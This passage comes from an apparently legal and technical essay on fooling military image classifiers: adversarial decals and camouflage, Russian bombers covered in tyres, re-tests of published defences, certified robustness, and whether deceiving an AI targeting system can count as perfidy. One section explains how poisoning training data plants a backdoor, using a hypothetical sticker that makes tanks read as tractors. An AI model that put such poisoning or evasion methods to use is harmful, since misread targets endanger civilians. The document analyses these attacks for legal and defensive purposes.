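A more recent test found no effect. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured which colours their printer could produce and designed a decal using only those. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles from above, with and without the decal, at distances equivalent to flying at 12 to 49 metres. The decal never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs within the range of heights they had simulated.

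The 21 failures are limited evidence that the decal does not work, because a decal that worked 13.3 per cent of the time would still fail 21 times in a row in about one experiment in twenty. The experiment therefore cannot rule out success rates below 13.3 per cent, including the 12.1 per cent found in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

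Their simulations are perhaps more informative than the photographs. Against one model, with the camera almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres and less than 4 per cent of the time above 50 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern's fine detail. They also tried an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles. Against detectors, the ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success, which casts doubt on any high success rate published without such a comparison.

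Other teams report far more success with patterns that cover more of the vehicle. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car defeated detectors 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the type of detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns projected onto 3D-printed cars that hid every car in a small set of images. None of these experiments used a weapon's own software. They make it likely that such patterns can work at close range on a known detector, but they don't show how often the patterns would work on a battlefield.

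Many of the patterns are also garish. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which treats them as both a possible tool for friendly forces and an enemy threat, notes that they look very different from established camouflage. A detector might miss a soldier wearing one, while a human sentry might spot the soldier very easily.

### Tampering before deployment

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers left the model alone and changed its input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier and tampers with the data used to train the model. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that causes errors only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

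*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that when a customer pays someone else to train a network, the trainer can plant a fault in it. The network performed as well as the best available on the customer's own test images, but misread road signs that carried a particular sticker. The fault could survive retraining for a different task, with accuracy still falling by 25 per cent on average when the sticker was present.

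A saboteur could corrupt a military supplier's training data by taking thousands of images of vehicles with a small yellow triangle and labelling them all "tractor". The finished classifier might pass every ordinary test and then ignore any tank with a yellow triangle. The saboteur may have acted years earlier, before the war, and the tank crew may know only that someone told them to paint a triangle. Anyone investigating a wrong strike by such a system would need to examine the supplier and the training records as well as what was in front of the camera that day.

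### Tyres on Russian bombers

Armies can also confuse image-recognition software without computing a pattern to fool it. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels, an air base nearly 500 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with long-range drones. It had also received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which find their target in the last part of the flight by comparing infrared images with a stored library. Their software may be simpler than a neural network, but an unexpected outline can also make a target harder for it to recognise.

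Russia most likely put tyres on its aircraft to confuse image-matching software, though some observers thought they were padding against drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was speaking at *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a panel discussion at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as official confirmation of Russia's intent. Moore's quoted words describe the effect on software and don't establish why Russia used the tyres. However, Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, which would do nothing to stop a drone but might attract a missile guided by the shape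 of an aircraft.

It is unclear how well the tyres work. Footage of Ukraine's small-drone attack on several bomber bases on 1 June 2025 showed tyres on the wings of some aircraft, according to Forecast International's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Bomber Fleet in Elaborate Drone Plot* (2025). Some drones approached slowly and headed for the most vulnerable point. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that, for at least part of the raid, Ukraine had trained algorithms on images of Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums. But these were first-person-view drones, which a pilot can steer through a camera, so the raid shows little about how tyres affect a missile that has to find its target alone.

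If the tyres are meant to confuse missiles, they are a ruse, because they mislead the enemy only about whether a bomber is parked at that spot. Under Article 37, the tyres are camouflage and the painted silhouettes are decoys. This is true even though the deception is aimed at software, because a ruse does not require a false belief about legal protection.

Suppose a missile failed to recognise a bomber covered in tyres, flew on and killed a family in a house beyond the runway. Russia would not have broken the rule on deception, though it might have to explain under Article 58 why it kept bombers so close to housing. Ukraine's planners would have had a duty to take precautions to protect the family when they chose the missile and its route. After autumn 2023 they could hardly claim they had no warning about the tyres, and they would have had good reason to find out what the missile does when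 it finds no match.

### What a real attacker wants, knows and can do

Tyres on a wing are plainly visible, unlike the changes that made a classifier label images of other things as ostriches. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers had concentrated far too much on invisible changes. They found that well over fifty papers on defences made much the same assumptions, namely that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a strict numerical limit. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and could not find a compelling one.

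The real attackers in their examples are much less constrained. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A thief unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face doesn't need to hide the fake from anyone. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could put carefully designed stickers on it, but could also knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

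Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want one particular wrong label or accept any error. Some attackers know how the model works internally, while others can only submit inputs and see the outputs. They may have to preserve part of the input, as a spammer has to preserve the advertisement, or they may be free to submit anything. It also matters who moves first and whether the two sides can respond to each other.

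The tyres Russia puts on the wings of parked bombers fit this description easily. They work if the missile's software fails to recognise a bomber, whatever it identifies instead. Russia may know little about that software. It can put almost anything on a parked aircraft, provided the crew can remove it before flying. Each side can also keep adapting to the other. Moore complained that if it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

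Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety can still be useful, for deniability or to keep a trick working for longer before anyone notices, and both matter in war. A subtle change also seems more useful when an operator looks at each image before a strike, because the operator would notice a garish pattern. But the enemy then has to deceive the operator as well as the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that at a checkpoint with both face-recognition software and a guard, an intruder would rather have a good mask that fools both than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

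An old-fashioned disguise is the military equivalent of the good mask. A haystack over a tank, or an ambulance's paint and markings, may deceive both the operator and the classifier. A person checking each target would recognise the turtle at once, which is a strong reason to require such checks. But the requirement may also push some deceivers from strange patterns towards disguises that mean something to people, and a few of those are perfidious.

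### The size of a change and what it means

Machine-learning researchers usually sort deceptions by how much of the input the attacker changes and how much access the attacker has to the model. Lawyers look at what a signal means and what its sender intended, so a deception that ranks high by one set of criteria can rank low by the other.

A researcher would find a red cross stencilled on the side of an ammunition truck crude, because it covers a small part of the vehicle and requires no knowledge of anyone's software. In law it is an improper use of the emblem, and it becomes perfidy if the crew rely on it to kill enemy soldiers. A pattern that only makes the truck hard to detect is camouflage, even if it covers the whole truck and the army calculated it with a stolen copy of the enemy's classifier.

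The distinction between wanting one particular wrong label and accepting any error is closer to legal intent, but the two match only loosely. Athalye and colleagues chose the label "rifle" at random, whereas an army that deliberately makes its trucks register as ambulances has chosen a label with a legal meaning.

An army could also get that label by accident. Suppose it designs a pattern only to lower the score for "truck". Some other final score must rise, and it might be the one for "ambulance". If the enemy's system holds its fire as a result, the army has benefited from a protected status it never meant to claim. That is not perfidy, because the army did not intend to betray the enemy's trust. But if the army discovers why the enemy is not shooting, and then sends more trucks in the same pattern to get close and open fire, it will be much harder to argue that it lacked that intent.

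## How well published defences hold when the attacker adapts

A deployer owes civilians only feasible precautions, so its responsibility depends partly on how well anyone can protect a classifier from being fooled. Researchers began publishing defences soon after the first adversarial examples appeared, and others have tried to break them. The results show fairly precisely how much protection a deployer can get.

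### Average and worst-case error

A classifier's accuracy in ordinary tests is a poor guide to its accuracy when an enemy chooses the images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists both figures. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range. An ordinary classifier labels 94.78 per cent of the untouched photographs correctly and none of the attacked ones. Two models published as defences score 93.79 and 93.68 per cent on untouched photographs, but under attack the first scores 0.26 per cent and the second 73.71 per cent.

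Ordinary accuracy is the share of images a classifier labels correctly in whatever sample it is tested on. Accuracy under attack counts an image as correctly labelled only if the attacker finds no permitted change that makes the classifier wrong. Suppose a classifier misreads a truck in one in 10,000 ways of arranging its tarpaulin. A test on a thousand trucks with randomly arranged tarpaulins has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, but an enemy who discovers the bad arrangement can use it on every truck.

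Nearly all classifiers have such flaws unless their developers trained them to resist attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used a milder test for its main results because RobustBench's standard attack cut almost every ordinary model's accuracy to below 10 per cent.

### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way allowed:

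min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ], with every entry of *δ* between −*ε* and *ε*

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for the attacker's change. *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, E is the average over the training images, and *ε* limits how much each number in the image may change. In practice, a program changes each image in a batch in a few small steps, each chosen to increase the error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images and moves on to the next batch. This search only approximates the worst change, and if it is weak, the trained model will resist only weak attacks.

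The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1,000 kinds in larger photographs.

| Model | Test | Limit on change | Untouched images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
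| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Leaderboard's best, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Most robust, 2024 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| Most robust, 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

As Bunzel noted in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top figures have not changed for two years. Even the best model gets more than a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs wrong, although the attacks alter the photographs only slightly and there are only ten possible labels.

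Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, robust models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same design. The most robust model was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary model, which scored 91 per cent. In a weapon, the extra errors would include mistakes about civilians in scenes where nobody was attempting deception.

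Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. If the best ordinary ImageNet model got every attacked image wrong, the most robust model would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had changed more than about 16 per cent of the images. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and an enemy would save its deceptions for when a mistake does the most damage.

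The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. A model trained against faint changes across the whole image gains little protection against other kinds, such as a bright patch in one corner.

### Two re-tests of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and whose designers had argued that they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, which disrupt an attack program's calculation of how each small change to an image affects the classifier's score. Some of these defences rounded the image's numbers into coarse steps, so that a small change usually had no effect. Others randomly altered each image, so that the calculation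 gave a different answer every time. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the usual attack programs could no longer find them.

The researchers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the direction of change. For defences that used random alterations, they averaged over many random draws, as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle had averaged over many views. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The two defences that did not hide the direction of change both used forms of adversarial training, and their claimed accuracy held up.

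One team protected its classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image, and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out an attack of that kind and cut the accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero. Another team added coarse rounding to adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. The true figure was at most 30 per cent, lower than adversarial training achieves without the rounding.

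Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences, twelve for images and one for speech, and got around them all. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but some teams had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack program to maximise a quantity that did not reliably lead to wrong labels, or had stopped it too early.

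Existing techniques were enough to defeat one defence that combined several models. Its reported accuracy under attack was 48 per cent. Tripling the size of each step in the attack cut this to 26 per cent. Running the attack for 250 steps brought it to 10 per cent, and repeating it from different starting points brought it to 7 per cent. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, then reduced it to zero.

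Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences because each illustrated a different idea, so the sample is not random, but they did not drop any defence after seeing the results. They say only that nobody had shown that the ideas behind the defences worked, not that the ideas are worthless.

Good researchers made these mistakes partly because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A developer who stops searching for attacks early also gets a better result to report. A figure for accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit that a stronger attack could lower, and a military buyer should read a supplier's figure that way.

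### What later tests found

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. One recent case is a defence that combines a model's judgements of an image at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its accuracy under attack from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. Attackers also make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct the results in an earlier version of their report because a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the defence was meant to handle.

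Designers can also hide a defence's weakness by accident. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model that seemed to be 90.8 per cent accurate under a standard attack when its true accuracy was below 20 per cent. The cause was an extra network, made only of ordinary parts, placed in front of the classifier.

Breaking defences used to take an expert's time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents a paper and its code and asking them for images that defeat the defence. In early 2025 the best agent succeeded against 21 per cent of the defences in real research code. In the conference version, several agents together broke 37 per cent. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, and much stronger models have appeared since. An army without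 specialists in this field can probably now get a competent adaptive attack fairly cheaply, at least if it has a copy of the classifier.

### Guarantees against small changes

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, which no later attack can overturn as long as the attacker stays within its assumptions. The best known for large images is randomized smoothing. The deployer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label cannot change as long as the attacker's total change to the image is smaller than

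*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*ₐ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*ᵦ is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image.

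Suppose *σ* is 0.5, *p*ₐ is 0.9 and *p*ᵦ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof finds the classifier that would be easiest to fool. An attacker's change shifts the cloud of noisy copies by some distance *d*. Among all two-label classifiers that give the top label to 90 per cent of the original cloud, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the top label's share of the shifted cloud is Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5), which stays above one half until *d* reaches 0.64. Any real classifier with the same 90 per cent share does at least as well. Nobody can calculate *p*ₐ exactly for a neural network, so the deployer estimates it from many noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

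A radius of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each number can move by 0.64 / √150,528, or about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. Turning a single pixel from mid-grey to white exceeds the limit. A patch that covers 2 per cent of the image and moves each number in the patch by 0.5 makes a total change of about 27, more than forty times the radius.

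Stronger noise gives a larger guaranteed radius but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67 per cent of untouched images right. At a radius of 3.0 they could guarantee only 12 per cent, and accuracy on untouched images fell to 44 per cent. Later methods do better on easy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a guarantee for 92 per cent of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25. But the review of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that the guaranteed radius is typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method needs a lot of computing.

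### Guarantees against patches

Enemies are more likely to use something visible, and some guarantees cover visible patches too. PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank mask, classifies what is left, and repeats this with the mask in enough different places that at least one hides the attacker's patch completely. If the classifier gives the correct label for every combination of two masks, no single patch up to the assumed size can change the final answer.

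According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of untouched ImageNet images correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch and any position in the image, which makes it much more useful than one against invisible changes.

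The result does not necessarily hold for other images. When researchers applied PatchCleanser to traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image, it could guarantee a correct classification for only 1.7 per cent of images with one network and 4.8 per cent with another, because the networks had not been trained on partly covered signs and misclassified them. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) raised the figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent by training the networks on masked images. The method runs the network 666 times for each image, so a drone examining 30 images a second would need about 20,000 runs a second.

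All the patches in the traffic-sign test were digital, and the guarantees depend on the assumed patch size. *CertMask* (2025) describes patches covering 1 to 3 per cent of an ImageNet picture as common in this research. Camouflage over a whole vehicle would often cover more of the picture than that, and tyres spread along both wings of a bomber might too. The proof does not cover such cases, so a deployer would need other evidence that the classifier can handle them.

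### More sensors and human checks

Adding classifiers that read the same photograph helps little. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak" after attacking a defence in which three models voted on each image. They cut its accuracy to 1.5 per cent by attacking the average of the three models' scores.

A different kind of sensor should help more, because the enemy has to deceive it by different physical means. Paint that makes a truck look like a tractor does not hide the heat of its engine from an infrared camera. If each sensor were independently fooled 20 per cent of the time, both would be fooled together only 4 per cent of the time. But an enemy who knows about both sensors will look for one disguise that works on both, such as a decoy tank with a heater inside, and both will then be fooled together far more often.

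The benefit also depends on how the system combines the sensors. If it strikes only when both indicate a tank, someone who wants it to hit a civilian truck has to fool both, but someone who wants to hide a tank has to fool only one. If either sensor's reading is enough for a strike, the reverse is true. The first rule protects civilians better, but the deployer misses more targets.

People are a more independent check on a classifier than another classifier is. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust models confidently labelled differently. For example, one model labelled a picture a garbage truck and the other a military plane. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model's labels matched people's choices about half the time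 on the pictures made to split it from another model. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time.

The average had to be 50 per cent, because whenever two models disagreed and a person had to pick one of their two labels, exactly one model matched the person. The more useful finding is that people did not consistently agree with any one model. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Even a well-defended classifier therefore makes mistakes that most people would not make, and a human check can catch some of them.

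The participants could study each picture for as long as they liked, but an operator watching grainy video from a moving drone may have only a few seconds. A good conventional disguise may also deceive the operator. Operators usually see only what the software flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles on a road, an operator who examined the 29 or so that the classifier flagged could save the 20 that were not tanks, but would never see the tank it missed. The check can therefore catch the errors that most endanger civilians, provided that someone can still stop the strike. A missile that chooses its target in the last seconds of flight may leave no time for that, so planners would have to make the check before launch or choose another weapon.

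## A false medical convoy: can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

An operator who approves each strike can catch some of the targets a classifier misidentifies. But the software might hold fire without an operator's review, and an enemy can exploit this by making its vehicles seem protected. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, who research military law and technology, describe such a case in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026).

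In one scenario, an AI surveillance system watches a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. The vehicles broadcast recognised humanitarian codes, move as medical evacuations usually do, and have digital signatures that match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy medical and recommends not attacking it. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy, which has no people aboard, releases loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which kill some of the unprepared defenders.

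The scenario is invented, but weapons that select their own targets already exist. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. If one of those drones had spared a vehicle because it resembled an ambulance, no person would have made that judgement.

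### The elements of perfidy in the convoy case

Most elements of perfidy are easy to find here. The codes are a false claim to the legal protection given to medical vehicles. The people who programmed the codes and sent the convoy intended a betrayal, because they wanted the vehicles to get as deep as possible into contested ground before releasing the drones. People died within minutes because the weapons had held fire, so the causal link is direct.

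Armies have no duty to mark their land vehicles, so the same robots could lawfully have approached in the dark with their transmitters off.

It is hard to say whom the convoy deceived. Article 37 concerns winning an adversary's confidence so that they believe a legal protection applies, and nobody in the scenario formed any belief about the convoy. The defenders who died may not have known it was there. In the *Tallinn Manual*'s example of the false surrender email, the people killed had not been deceived either, but their commander had.

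### The case for requiring a deceived human

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts disagreed about a similar case. An attacker disguises malicious software as a manufacturer's update and sends it to the pacemakers of enemy officials. The pacemakers install it automatically, and some of the officials die. Most of the experts considered this perfidy. A minority disagreed, arguing that "confidence presupposes human involvement", and Price agrees with them.

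Price argues mainly from the wording of the law. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and nobody can kill or injure an object. The International Criminal Court's elements of treacherous killing and the American statute on military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". A computer processes information without believing anything, and the commander remains responsible for judging who is legally protected.

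Kwik (2024) took the same position in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on ways of fooling military AI. Kwik wrote that machines cannot be fooled into anything because "they are just executing their programming", but presented this as a preliminary thought. The article also sets out the alternative of treating the system as an extension of its deployer's will, so that whoever fools the system fools the deployer.

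Velenczei argued in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) that perfidy requires a victim capable of subjective reliance, which AI systems lack. In an example Velenczei took from the legal scholar William Boothby, a weapon is programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy raises one in order to attack. The enemy has invited confidence, but Velenczei doubted that the weapon could feel confidence. The chance that an autonomous system could be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was therefore "highly limited, if not impossible", at least on current understandings.

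Price also thinks states should not widen the rule. Private companies own most of the world's networks, so hidden military software nearly always looks civilian. If that counted as perfidy, most cyber operations would be illegal and states would ignore the ban. Price adds that armies should guard their own systems. A force may lawfully use passwords stolen from its enemy, because the enemy is expected to protect them, but it generally may not fight under the enemy's flag.

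These arguments work better for the pacemaker than for the convoy. The pacemaker installs the update because it looks authentic, and its software makes no use of civilian status. The surveillance system does label medical vehicles, and its designers made it recommend restraint towards vehicles with that label because the law requires it. A humanitarian code is also more like a flag than a password. Price explains that flags need legal protection because they cannot work if armies hide them or keep changing them, and the same is true of a code that every army must be able to recognise.

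### The functional view

White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that the surveillance system neither believes nor trusts. They think the test should be whether the signal induced the other side, human or machine, to act as the law requires toward protected people and objects. The surveillance system labelled the convoy as medical and the weapons did not fire, so by this functional test the defending side relied on the signal.

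They propose a narrow definition of AI-to-AI perfidy with four parts:

- someone simulates a sign of protection that a machine can read;
- they design the deception to exploit the way the enemy's system recognises such signs;
- the enemy's system responds with restraint, for instance by holding fire;
- they exploit that restraint to harm people.

The definition covers only deliberate conduct by the people who design or operate the deceiving system. It leaves out cases where a system learns such a trick by itself and no one foresaw it.

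Kwik and Velenczei appear on both sides of the debate because they have changed how they read the treaty, though not how they view machines. In their joint essay, they argue from the purpose of the ban, which is to keep signals of protection reliable enough for enemies to act on. A false medical code damages that reliability whether a sentry or a computer receives it. Both had left room for this argument earlier. Kwik had described the system as a possible extension of the deployer's will. Velenczei had noted a growing debate over whether functional decisions could count as belief, and had called for a fresh look at what the law is meant to protect.

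Price calls this kind of argument the strongest objection to requiring a human victim, and tests it with two more versions of the pacemaker case. In one, the official has to approve the update on a phone. In the other, the malicious software first switches the pacemaker to automatic updates. The official dies in all three versions, but on Price's reading only the version with the approval is perfidy. Price admits that this distinction seems arbitrary but defends it because the official was a lawful target and the wrong in perfidy is the deception. If no person was deceived, the death does not reduce people's trust in each other's communications.

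That last step seems wrong in the convoy's case. The defending army will investigate, find the false codes in its records and trust such codes less. The next genuine medical convoy will be in more danger, just as it would be if the enemy had fooled a human sentry.

The deceived human may also be whoever set up the surveillance system to spare vehicles that send humanitarian codes. That person presumably trusted the codes, and the convoy betrayed that trust. Price could reply that Article 37 seems to require a belief about this particular convoy, not just a general trust in codes. But if the treaty requires a human victim, the person who configured the system is a plausible one.

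The functional view is the better reading of Article 37, at least for a system designed to apply the law, but it is harder to use in a criminal trial. Under the Rome Statute, judges must interpret crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy. The elements of treacherous killing, which Corn sets out in full, require that the accused invited the belief of one or more combatants and then killed "such person or persons". On a literal reading, the people killed must be among those whose belief the accused invited. A court might well acquit the convoy's commander, even if the commander's state had breached Article 37.

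### When an operator believes the signal too

Suppose the surveillance system shows its label to an operator, who sees "medical", believes it and tells the weapons crew to hold fire. The false codes have now deceived a person through a machine. Kwik and Velenczei both think the argument for perfidy is easier here. Price's reading leads to the same result, because this is the version in which the official approves the update.

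Operators usually see only what the software flags as a target, so a convoy it has labelled medical may never appear on their screens. Even when a weapon is under human control in the usual sense, with a person approving every attack, a false medical convoy can therefore escape attack without anyone forming a belief about it.

If perfidy required a human victim, the legality of the deception would depend on which labels the deployer's operators reviewed, which the deceiver probably would not know. The same convoy using the same codes could be perfidious against a brigade whose operators review every label, and lawful under Article 37 against a neighbouring brigade whose operators review only targets. The second brigade would have less legal protection because it relied more on automation.

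### Noise that the model reads as "medical"

In another variant, the convoy replaces the humanitarian code with a signal that sounds like random noise, but that its engineers have designed to make the enemy's model label the source a medical convoy. A person listening to the signal would hear no claim to protection. A similar technique made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle, but here the chosen label has legal consequences.

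White, Kwik and Velenczei would still treat this as perfidy if the engineers deliberately produced the protected label and the convoy then exploited the enemy's restraint. They give a similar example from computer networks, in which a defensive program classifies an intruder as protected because its traffic pattern resembles a humanitarian organisation's. The intruder forges no emblem, but the traffic pattern has the same effect as one, and the program takes no action against it. They also concede that such signals make it harder to separate perfidy from electronic warfare and lawful ruses.

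The engineers' goal matters, as it did for the army whose camouflage happened to register as an ambulance. Kwik calls the deception a *specific false negative* if the deceiver wants a protected label and an *agnostic false negative* if any harmless label will do. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law is easier to prove in the first case. Henderson and colleagues draw a similar line for unmanned vessels. An underwater drone shaped like a fish is closer to camouflage than to perfidy if the enemy merely assumes it is harmless, because perfidy requires a deliberate effort to win the enemy's confidence about legal status.

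Computer-designed signals may leave unusually good evidence of this goal. The program that designed the turtle's pattern specified the label that the pattern was meant to produce. A program written to raise the score for "medical" would show that its makers wanted the vehicle classified as medical, while one written only to lower the score for "military vehicle" would support a claim of camouflage. But investigators would need the code, which the other side is unlikely to hand over during a war. A state could also claim that its vehicles had learned the trick in training without anyone intending it. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect such disputes to require forensic access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices.

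The argument from purpose is weaker for noise than for false codes. If the convoy uses real humanitarian codes, the defending army can protect itself only by trusting those codes less, which endangers genuine convoys. Engineers may be able to retrain the model to ignore noise without changing how the weapons respond to real codes. Noise does lasting damage to protection mainly if the army cannot find the flaw and stops trusting the model's "medical" label altogether.

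Price imagines fighters wearing stickers that a weapon identifies as a red cross but that people cannot recognise as one. To deal with such disguised signals, Price would prefer states to extend a different rule, the ban on misusing emblems, to cover images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. This would be clearer than stretching the word "confidence", and it would apply even when nobody is hurt. But civilians have no emblem, so the extended ban would not cover a pattern that makes a machine classify a fighter as a civilian. On Price's own account, protections that have no recognised sign are covered by the rule on perfidy.

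### Attacks that destroy only machines

Suppose the false medical convoy destroys six unmanned guns and a radar, and hurts nobody. Without a death, injury or capture, there is no breach of Article 37. The functional view gives the same answer, because the definition that White, Kwik and Velenczei propose requires harm to people. The false codes may still breach the separate ban on misusing protective signals.

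This gap will matter more if armies replace soldiers at the front with machines, because the trick damages trust in medical codes just as much when it destroys a robot as when it kills the robot's operator.

Corn's proposal to punish attempted perfidy would close part of the gap. Corn imagines a soldier who pretends to be a civilian, surprises the enemy and pulls the trigger, but the rifle jams. Nobody is hurt, but the soldier has done everything needed to commit the crime. Under the Rome Statute's rule on attempts, the accused is liable if they took a "substantial step" towards the crime and failed for reasons outside their control.

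Corn would apply this test narrowly. The accused must have feigned protected status immediately before engaging the enemy, or while close enough that the enemy could be watching. A convoy that sends medical codes while a surveillance system is observing it, with munitions ready to launch, would meet this test. Corn would also convict a soldier who arrives in disguise, sees more enemy troops than expected and turns back. A soldier who freely and completely gives up the plan would escape punishment, as the Rome Statute provides.

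It is unclear whether the present rule already covers attempts. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says in one paragraph, which Price cites, that an attempted or unsuccessful act falls within the ban. The preceding paragraph, which Corn quotes, describes a "grey area", between perfidy and ruses, that the treaty does not explicitly punish. The *Tallinn Manual* experts also disagreed about attempts.

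Even Corn's proposal would not cover every attack on machines, because an attempt to kill requires an intention to kill. If the convoy's commander hoped to hit the defenders but the drones struck empty vehicles, that is attempted perfidy. There was no attempt to kill if the commander wanted only to destroy the guns and knew that no one was near them.

### The compliance paradox

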